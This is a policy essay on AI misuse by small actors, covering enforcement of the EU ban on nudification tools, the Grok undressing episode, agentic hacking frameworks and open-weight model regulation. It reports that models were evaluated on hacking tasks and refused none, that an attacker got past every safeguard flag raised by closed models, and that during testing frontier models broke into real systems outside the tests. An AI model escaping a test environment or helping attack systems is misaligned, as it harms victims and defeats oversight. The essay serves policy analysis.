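Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The Act requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

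According to the law firm Steptoe, the ban applies to providers of systems designed to make such images. It also applies to providers of systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce them because of their design, training or features, unless the provider has "reasonable and sufficient" safeguards. A site that advertises undressing is therefore banned outright, while a general photo editor breaks the ban only if it can reliably produce these images and its maker has done too little to prevent it.

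Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers who put systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act is less clear about people who publish only an adapted model. The ban refers to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system rather than a system in itself. An uploader could therefore argue that the person who builds a website around the model breaks the law, and that the uploader does not.

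On the morning the ban began, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most visited nudification sites in Germany and Italy. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of fake images, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

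One day is too short to judge a law, because an authority needs time to identify an operator and open a case. Italy and Germany have both named their AI authorities, so missing institutions do not explain why the sites were still available there. It is more worrying that most operators kept their sites available despite having more than four months' notice after the EU published the ban.

The services' main response seems to have been asking users to confirm that the person in the photo has agreed. A dishonest user can get past that question with one click, so it is hard to see how a regulator could accept it as a sufficient safeguard. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight started making a nude version without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

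An invented face can't prove a breach, either in this test or in an investigation, because the ban on sexual images protects identifiable people. But uploading a real person's photo could harm that person. Mantzarlis suggests either letting regulators see how the services process images or giving them legal protection to test the services with photos donated by volunteers.

The European Commission began by questioning the large companies that help users find these services. According to NewsIreland.EU, it sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent nudification tools from spreading. If the companies respond by removing apps and adverts, they could affect many services at once. But about half the traffic to the leading sites comes from people who already know the address and visit directly.

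Blocking the sites across the EU would not affect most of their traffic. EU users made 6.3 million of the 38 million visits in October 2026, or about one in six.

### Lawsuits and seizures in the United States

American authorities have mostly used older laws against sites and their operators. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 heavily used nudification sites. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. Blocking only California has the same weakness as Itai Tech's block on British visitors.

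In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI app to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Indicator later found that Meta had run at least 9,156 adverts for 11 nudification tools since 10 September 2025, which brought Indicator's count for the year to more than 25,000. In December 2026, Mantzarlis again found adverts on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten leading sites.

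Prosecutors have also seized web addresses. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized sites that had published fake nudes of women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 domain names of sites with fake videos of more than 1,200 people (Greig, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, 2026). Bragg would not say whether arrests or charges would follow. Without them, the sites' owners may keep their model and their money.

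ISD found that many nudification services belong to a smaller number of connected operators who share hosting and branding, which helps them avoid enforcement. Closing sites one at a time has not visibly reduced the trade. But nobody has published a count of how many closed sites reopened under new names, so it is unclear whether the remaining sites are old businesses or new competitors.

British figures can be used to separate the effect of low fines from that of regulators' limited reach. Of ISD's 181 sites, 163 were available from the UK on 1 April 2026. Two of these checked visitors' ages, 61 asked visitors to click a button confirming they were 18, and 100 did neither. By then the duty to check ages on pornography sites had been in force for eight months, and Ofcom had fined Itai Tech more than four months earlier. The maximum fine was at least £18 million for a service of any size.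 If low caps on fines were the main reason for the trade's growth, we would expect far more of these sites to have complied in Britain.

The services already had tens of millions of visitors in 2023, before any part of the EU AI Act applied, so the Act's reduced fines for small firms don't explain their early growth. They grew because the tools became cheap, the services' owners were hard to reach, and in many places no law clearly prohibited selling the tools. Reduced fines could still help the services survive in the future, particularly in Europe.

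### Grok

One of the most public episodes of AI undressing involved a large company's own closed model. Elon Musk's company xAI developed the chatbot Grok and built it into the social network X. Around the end of 2025, users began replying to photos that women had posted of themselves, publicly asking Grok to remove the women's clothes or change the pictures in other humiliating ways.

ISD searched X for requests to alter a woman's clothing or appearance and found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. X restricted access to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. Users still posted more than 33,000 such requests in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped carrying them out. Some of the sexualised images from December were still on X in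 late March.

Grok's developer could see what users asked for and could refuse at any time, yet it allowed the abuse to continue for weeks. No small firm, open-weight model or lenient rule for SMEs was involved, so serious harm of this kind does not come only from small actors. The episode also shows that the central control a closed model allows protects people only when the company uses it.

ISD counted requests on X but visitors to the small services, so its figures cannot show which produced more images. The small services were already drawing millions of visitors years before the Grok scandal. Grok's images, however, appeared publicly beneath the posts of the women they depicted, where the women's friends and colleagues could see them.

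After journalists and governments objected, X changed one product, and the change affected all its users within days. Reuters reported on 26 January that the EU had opened an investigation into the company. Nudification sites, by contrast, have separate operators, and national authorities have to find them and deal with them one by one.

When Grok began to refuse, some of its users may have turned to those sites. That would be risk migration caused by a large company's restrictions, much as mortgage lending moved to shadow banks. ISD's visitor figures are averages for December to March, so they can't show a change in mid-January. Comparing weekly traffic to the same sites before and after 14 January would be a fairly simple test.

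## Cyberattacks using open models and cheap agents

A nudification service needs a public website and paying customers, so an authority can at least see what it sells. People who break into computers hide their identities and often their tools. AI regulators have little effect on these criminal users, but the attacks are an important test of whether small actors can now do serious harm with open-weight models and cheap agents.

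### The rise that Britain reported

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks. Developers designed these programs for red teaming, in which an organisation asks specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. A framework gives AI agents a goal and a set of tools, keeps track of what they learn and lets them try again when something fails. Criminals have used the same programs to attack organisations without their consent.

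Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. The low cost depends on the model behind the framework. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes NCSC officials, who wrote that attackers use "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell illicit access to a model on someone else's servers, so the developer of a closed model may see only the reseller's account.

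This finding has one of the more direct links to AI among the autumn's evidence, because the NCSC connected the incidents to particular frameworks. But a "marked rise" is a judgement, not a count, and the officials' explanation was that attackers used open models "or" bought access to closed ones, so it is unclear how many did each.

The timing of the rise in attacks is also uncertain. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that a comparable rise in attacks had not yet appeared. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) gave much the same account in early November. Either most of the rise came late in the autumn, or the NCSC recognised it only in retrospect.

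### Japan's 830 reports in sixteen days

Japan has exact numbers, but their link to AI is weaker. Businesses there must report serious leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission's paper on recent trends in leaks involving unauthorised access, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), gives the number of such reports.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting more than 100,000 people |
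|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 45 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's and more than nine times the rate in spring. The number of large leaks rose about as steeply as the total, so additional reports of minor leaks do not explain the increase. Reports were already increasing before October. Companies filed 1,256 reports in the previous financial year, or about 105 a month, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

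However, the commission counts reports, and one attack can produce many. When a company hands its customers' data to a contractor, both may report the same event. On 13 November an attack on one supplier, Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each had filed a report, that attack would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the commission received between April and mid-October. The article also cites a private survey that counted 52 breaches in November at providers of cloud services to businesses, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer. Attacks on shared suppliers could therefore explain part of October's jump.

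Other features of the data lower the total. It leaves out banks, telecom companies and others that report through a different ministry, and the figures are preliminary.

The commission's paper does not mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, which is plausible given what Britain saw in the same weeks, but nobody has published the share that used AI. The reports also do not identify the attackers. One criminal group, several governments or hundreds of amateurs could have caused the 830 reports, so the figure is not evidence that harm has moved to small actors.

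### The FBI's warnings

On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it. It links the campaigns to AI through signs of automation, such as very fast decisions and quick changes after a failed attempt. The warning doesn't give the number of incidents, and Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI announced no arrests or charges and named no perpetrators. She adds that CISA, the American cyber defence agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

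An earlier FBI alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, covers the framework that the NCSC also considers the most prominent. Its developer published ARTEX for free in July, and by August attackers were using it against organisations in finance, health care, energy and other sectors. In some intrusions they went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

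Victim counts in such alerts can change between versions. The FBI's document links ARTEX to an attack that gave access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, contains a version of the alert that mentions only attempted sign-ins.

The FBI and the NCSC seem to disagree about what the frameworks add. The FBI warns that people with minimal technical expertise can now run several complex attacks at once. According to Martin, the NCSC found that the tools give the typical attacker no new capability and exploit weaknesses that are already known. Both can be right if the techniques are old but more people can now use them. That would support the claim that small actors can do serious harm, but it would not show that their share of the harm has grown. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating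 cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both governments and criminals use ARTEX, and a tool that makes everyone faster could leave the shares unchanged.

Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security companies are turning away clients because they can't keep up with incidents. These companies blame AI, but others dispute that account.

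### Which models the attackers chose

ARTEX has no AI model of its own. Users connect it to an outside provider's model, either a closed one such as Claude or GPT or an open one such as DeepSeek or Kimi. The FBI reports that Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. It attributes this to a good balance of abilities, a fairly low price and no visible resistance to requests presented as security testing.

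Price matters only to someone who pays for use, so at least some of these attackers probably rented the model from a hosting service instead of running it privately. The FBI's evidence shows that attackers favour cheap models with weak safeguards, but it doesn't show that the ability to download the weights was decisive.

The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Johnson quotes its analyst Eric Loui, who called the open models these groups use "older models" whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a health care organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent the name of the target and asked for a way in, with almost no further instruction. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a weakness. Uren (2026) wrote in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models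 sped up expert hackers but still could not run fully automated campaigns. The Argentine attack came fairly close to full automation, at least in its first stage.

### Tests of the Kimi models

Three generations of Moonshot's Kimi show how quickly open models have improved. In an independent evaluation that Uren describes, Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, did about as well on structured security tasks as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models released one to two months earlier. It was weaker at the harder work of finding and exploiting flaws.

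British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures how often a model can turn a known flaw into a complete, working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the assessment, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. A gap that wide matters most against well-defended targets, and less to someone who attacks thousands of neglected systems and needs only some of them to be vulnerable to a weaker model.

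Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Limiting an open model's ability is in principle a better safeguard than adding a filter, which users can delete. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on the British institute's new simulated networks. Without a test of the model from before the reduction, nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the reduction made.

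The targets in the institute's July tests were easier to attack than a well-run company. The new tests partly address this weakness, because one of the new networks has up-to-date basic protection, including antivirus software on every machine. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful run cost about $42. The testers switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it. A Kimi user would therefore get all the help with an attack that the tests measured, but an ordinary Mythos 5 customer would get less.

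In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". The agencies expected it to transform both attack and defence within months. Uren reads the statement as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from malicious users. The autumn's events fit the agencies' timetable, though the warning did not single out open models or small actors.

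### Misuse of closed models

One of the best-documented small attackers used closed models. OALABS Research obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker, a young man in Ethiopia with modest skills, gave the models vague requests, which they turned into plans and code. Uren reports that in more than 1,000 sessions the models flagged ten violations of their developers' rules, and the hacker got past every flag. Uren concludes that a developer often can't tell a criminal from a legitimate security tester without knowing who the user is. He also thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open model on his own machine, but nobody has tested this prediction.

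The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes from the first year of Anthropic's threat reports on misuse that attackers a company would once have dismissed may now be considerably more dangerous. The firm also cites Verizon's annual breach study, which found that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The increase is consistent with attackers getting help from AI, but the percentages alone don't show what caused it.

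The same models have also given attackers false results. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its chatbot had made up usernames and passwords and claimed to have extracted secrets that were in fact public. Models have improved a great deal since then, and an agent that tests each password finds out which ones are wrong.

Large developers have also caused intrusions by accident, with no criminals or small firms involved. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin).

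### Why the record is uneven

Developers cannot monitor downloaded models, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle to track their use and its effects. Misuse of a downloaded model usually becomes known only if victims or investigators recover evidence of which model the attacker ran.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with hosted closed models and 1,000 with downloaded open ones. Developers notice one in ten of the attacks that use closed models, and investigators separately identify the model used in one in fifty attacks from each group. The public record would then contain about 118 cases involving closed models and 20 involving open ones, a ratio of nearly six to one, even though criminals used the two equally often. A count of cases in developers' reports is therefore a poor guide to which kind of model does more harm. It also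 makes a company that looks hard for misuse and publishes the results seem to have a worse problem than one that does neither.

The example probably makes developers look better at recognising misuse than they are. The Ethiopian hacker's case became public because he worked from a hacked computer, where he left his files and edited his CV. The models' developers had the logs, but their systems flagged almost nothing.

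The evidence from ARTEX is biased in the other direction. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and the FBI expects many more to be hidden. An analysis of the systems investigators can reach will overrepresent careless attackers, who may prefer cheaper models than skilled attackers do. Some of the open panels may also belong to legitimate testers. DeepSeek's lead is therefore good evidence about the attackers investigators could examine, but weaker evidence about the rest.

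### A first AI-enabled terrorist attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) use a planning method called a pre-mortem, imagining that a much worse event has already happened and asking what led to it. Harvard's Belfer Center published the study on 15 October. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which leading developers and government AI institutes now treat as a credible concern.

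The study looks for mistakes that developers, distributors and governments might make at each stage of a model's life. It does not consider mistakes by small businesses that use AI. That scope fits the evidence from ordinary cybercrime, where criminals depend on the model's developer and supplier, and hardly at all on how a recruitment agency or a clinic uses AI.

It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack. Making predictions beforehand is useful because, after an attack, each side tends to explain it in a way that confirms what it already believed. The facts about a real attack that would matter most to the question of risk migration are how many people carried it out, whether their model was open or closed, and whether any company that supplied them had broken a rule or benefited from an exemption. Even with these facts, one attack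 could not establish a trend.

### What stricter rules for small deployers would change

The fourth step of the argument fails for criminal users, because lenient AI enforcement did not cause these attacks and ending it would not have stopped them. The attackers in South Korea and Argentina were already committing crimes. Even if the EU had given small deployers no concessions, and the AI Act's high-risk duties had begun and covered hacking, those duties would only have added to the rules the Ethiopian hacker was ignoring.

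Criminal law applies to these attackers, but the penalty they can expect depends mostly on whether the police can identify and reach them. AI may be making identification harder. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, so investigators can't recognise a group by its usual tools. Borders also make arrests harder. The hacker in Ethiopia gave away his full name, but a victim's police force would still need help from another country to arrest him. Press reports identify ARTEX's developer as a Chinese engineer, who denies responsibility for what others did with the program. He withdrew it on 8 October, but copies continue to spread.

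Police capacity matters as well. Operation Endgame, an international campaign against criminal services, recently disrupted a network that spread malicious software, taking down 106 servers and domains. Earlier targets often recovered. One service disrupted in May 2024 was back by October, and two others returned within three and six months. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn, but he thinks it is worthwhile because criminals have to spend time rebuilding and learn to distrust their suppliers. Enforcement also caused risk migration, as some customers of the closed services moved to a rival called Rhadamanthys until police took that down too.

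Some of the most serious attackers are beyond the reach of criminal penalties. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that states were linked to about 75% of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). These figures predate the autumn's rise and cover only critical infrastructure, so the share among attacks on ordinary businesses could be very different.

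Better security can deter criminals whom the police never catch. Suppose a successful break-in earns a criminal $2,000 and one attempt in fifty succeeds, so the average attempt brings in $40. If an attempt takes $500 of skilled labour, the criminal loses money. If an agent does the work for $5, the average profit is $35 per attempt. With a one in 100,000 chance of punishment per attempt, the penalty would have to be equivalent to a $3.5 million loss to cancel that profit. But if victims fix their most obvious weaknesses and only one attempt in 500 succeeds, the average attempt brings in $4, which is less than the agent costs.

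This is broadly the British agency's advice. Martin quotes its view that good practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen", because attackers are using known weaknesses such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections. The claim covers only attacks the agency has noticed. Today's frameworks are easy to detect because they generate so much traffic, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than their goals, which suggests that the old defences will remain relevant but have to work faster.

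Good practice is also harder than it sounds. The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn, according to the NCSC's chief executive. A company with no IT staff still has to install such fixes. Rapid patching seems to have contributed to recent outages in the United States, so even large organisations struggle with it.

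Lenient enforcement could still make victims easier to attack. If a regulator never checks whether small firms protect their data, criminals have more easy targets, and they may also be able to use the computing power of model servers that careless owners leave open. But most of the organisations in the news this autumn were large. In Japan they included Sony Life Insurance, Bandai Namco and All Nippon Airways, and an attack that reportedly used ARTEX compromised the European Commission. Concessions to small businesses do not explain these organisations' weaknesses. The case for inspecting suppliers is stronger, as the attack on Plaid shows, because even a small supplier can hold data for thousands of other companies.

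## Acting on model developers, hosts and payment firms instead

Small actors who misuse AI usually depend on larger organisations. A developer trained the model, a website distributes it, a cloud company rents out the computers, and a payment firm collects the money. These organisations are few and easy to find, and most can pay a fine. *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 blog post on dri.es, argues that each rule should target whoever controls the relevant decision. That principle leads to a different set of rules for each of the four kinds of organisation, because they see and control different things.

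| Point of control | What it can see | What it can stop | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Its own test results | Publication of the weights | Another developer's model |
| Site that hosts weights | Uploads, accounts, download counts | Downloads from that site | Copies elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | Customers and computing use, sometimes prompts | Use of its computers | Another provider or private hardware |
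| Payment or advertising firm | Merchants, sums, adverts | Income and some new customers | Intermediaries, other currencies, free sharing |

### The developer before release

Since nobody can recall published weights, the developer's best chance to prevent misuse comes before release. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test both the model they built and what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for people who lack the skill to do so themselves.

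A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gives defenders some time to prepare, but the weights still can't be recalled once they are published. Özcan and colleagues would make each degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety, so some models would never reach the last stage.

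Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to give more lasting protection. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far better than models patched afterwards, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. Methods that remove knowledge from a finished model are weaker, and researchers have undone some of them by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering has limits, because a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. Filtering is probably also less useful against hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

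### EU duties and the relief for open models

The EU AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to firms that build on the model;
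- adopt a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

Providers of open-source models have only the copyright and summary duties. To qualify for this relief, they must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information about its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. Many open-weight models don't qualify. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The Commission treats such terms as disqualifying, so Moonshot probably can't claim the relief for that model.

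This relief is a kind of lenient enforcement, but it depends on openness rather than company size, so a multinational can benefit as much as a start-up.

The relief ends when a model presents "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model, open or not, must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can't avoid this classification by pointing to its safeguards, which is sensible for open models because users can remove them. The duty to prevent theft, however, achieves little once the provider has published the model's weights.

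Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with these duties.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who retrains another organisation's model may become a provider too. Retraining meets the indicative threshold in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) if it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

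A worked example shows how high that is. A law firm trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own documents. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 750 long books. For language models of this type, the European Commission (2025) estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

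If the firm cannot know or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold depends on whether that model presents systemic risk. If it does, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is roughly 80,000 times the computation the firm used, and the firm would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens to reach it. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³, which is still about 800 times what the firm used.

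When the firm does know the original figure, the number of parameters cancels out, and the firm becomes a provider only if it trains the model on about a third as much text as the developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means 5 trillion tokens, or 50,000 times what the law firm used.

The threshold makes sense for paperwork, since a law firm that fine-tunes a model to write in its house style shouldn't have to document the model as if the firm had built it. Even above the threshold, a modifier has to document only its own changes. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify and says its approach may change.

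But the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The most dangerous changes can therefore be among the cheapest and fall far below the threshold.

The Commission may be able to close this gap, because the guidelines are not binding and their underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could decide that publishing a version without safeguards meets that test, however little computing the modification took. Even then, an anonymous uploader would be unlikely to file the documents required of a provider, though the site hosting the file could take it down.

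### Sites that host the weights

Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model is the person who uploads it, not the host. The largest host, Hugging Face, held more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Checking each one for ten minutes would take one person about 200 working years. Checking only the 500 most popular would take about two weeks, but would miss a model that imitates someone's classmate.

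Hosts can give users the information and rules that come with a model, but these are often limited. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a descriptive page, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences that allow almost any use.

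Even a written policy may have little legal force. American courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and it is unclear whether copyright, the basis of most open licences, covers model weights. A developer that found a breach would also need to identify the user. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on a model often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy.

Hosts could check the identity of people who upload or download the riskiest models. The Commission's guidelines allow reasonable user verification without losing the open-source relief, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country. Hosts could also block known harmful files automatically, as file-sharing services do with images of child abuse. Exact matching would miss a model whose weights had been changed slightly, so hosts would need methods that recognise altered versions.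 People can defeat those methods with some effort.

### Cloud companies

A cloud company that rents out computers knows who pays and how much computing they use, but not necessarily which model they run. One that runs the model for its customers also receives their prompts. OctoML, for example, generated images on Amazon's servers for users of the model-sharing site Civitai. OctoML executives had said that some of these images "could be categorized as child pornography", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The two companies announced new measures after 404 Media's investigation. A supplier can see serious abuse that the model's developer can't, but it may need a legal duty or press scrutiny before it acts.

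Large-scale computing is concentrated enough for such a duty to matter. Gomes cites research that found only 30 countries have cloud regions with graphics processors, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters. American influence extends to Chinese models too, because data centres full of American chips serve them (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). Checks by hosting companies could also have affected any ARTEX attackers who rented their models.

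Determined users can get around cloud controls by moving to a cloud company in another country, using someone else's account or running a smaller model at home. These alternatives become more valuable as a country relies more on cloud controls. Checks on every customer would also burden many lawful businesses. A US proposal to make cloud companies report some AI training by foreign customers never took effect.

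### Payment firms and Civitai

Payment firms know the merchant and the amounts paid, but usually not what a customer made with the product. They have power over a site because they can cut off its income. In 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and stopped people earning money from content that showed real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor still cut it off, and from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

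The same month, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, which it attributed to pressure from payment processors and to new laws in America and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). The ban did not require regulators to find the people who made the models.

Many of the removed models reappeared. When Civitai first mentioned the pressure, users formed a group on the chat service Discord to archive models, and it grew to more than 100 members. By July, users had uploaded over 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many other users moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which then tightened its rules under pressure from payment firms (404 Media (2025)).

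However, the archive was incomplete because Civitai disabled many models sooner than users expected. One member of the group said "many thousands" could not be saved. The 5,000 on Hugging Face equal about a seventh of the models of real people that researchers have found on public sites. This comparison is rough, because not all of the models the researchers found were on Civitai, and people also kept private copies. 404 Media expected the removals to slow the makers of non-consensual images only briefly, since the models' creators could publish them again.

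Pressure from payment firms worked faster than most regulators do, but with less accountability. 404 Media describes payment processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what is easily available online. Civitai's first bans covered fictional material as well as content that harms real people, and nobody outside the negotiations had a formal way to object. Governments could give payment firms a narrower task, with published grounds for cutting off a merchant and a right of appeal. Or they could leave the decision to a court, as British law does for some harmful sites.

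Payment firms have no power over someone who shares a model for free, and nudification services already use cryptocurrency intermediaries. Advertising firms have even less influence, because few visitors reach the leading nudification sites through display adverts.

### Banning models that fail a safety review

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open models but wants governments to ban those that fail a safety review. The US government's voluntary review of advanced models apparently leaves out open ones. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during testing, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. As MacCarthy argues, that plan is no reason to test the newer model less.

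MacCarthy rejects the usual objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding people, because most people get open models from large hosts or clouds, which the law can reach. A ban would push dangerous models into hidden markets that ordinary users and companies avoid, much as bans on other illegal goods do. For the ban to work, the reviewers would also have to test the model with its safeguards removed, because criminals would use that version.

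His critics are right that the most dangerous users are the hardest to stop. Suppose 9,000 casual users of a model each cause one unit of harm, and 1,000 determined ones each cause 20. A ban that stops 90% of the casual users and 10% of the determined ones cuts the number of users by 82% but the harm by only 35%. It would cut a larger share of the harm from fake nudes, where casual users do much of the damage, and a smaller share of the harm from sophisticated hacking.

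American free-speech law is another obstacle. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may be unlawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has passed works through the government's own purchasing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

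### Export controls

Export controls require companies to get a licence before supplying certain goods or technology to foreigners. In January 2025 a US rule applied these controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. The LessWrong essay *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that the rule exempted open models because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". The government began withdrawing the rule that May.

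The first actual control on an AI model came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled both models for everyone. The next day Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open model it advertised as free of borders, according to Lawfare. The control cut off access to both closed models within hours, but customers soon had an open alternative, though probably a weaker one.

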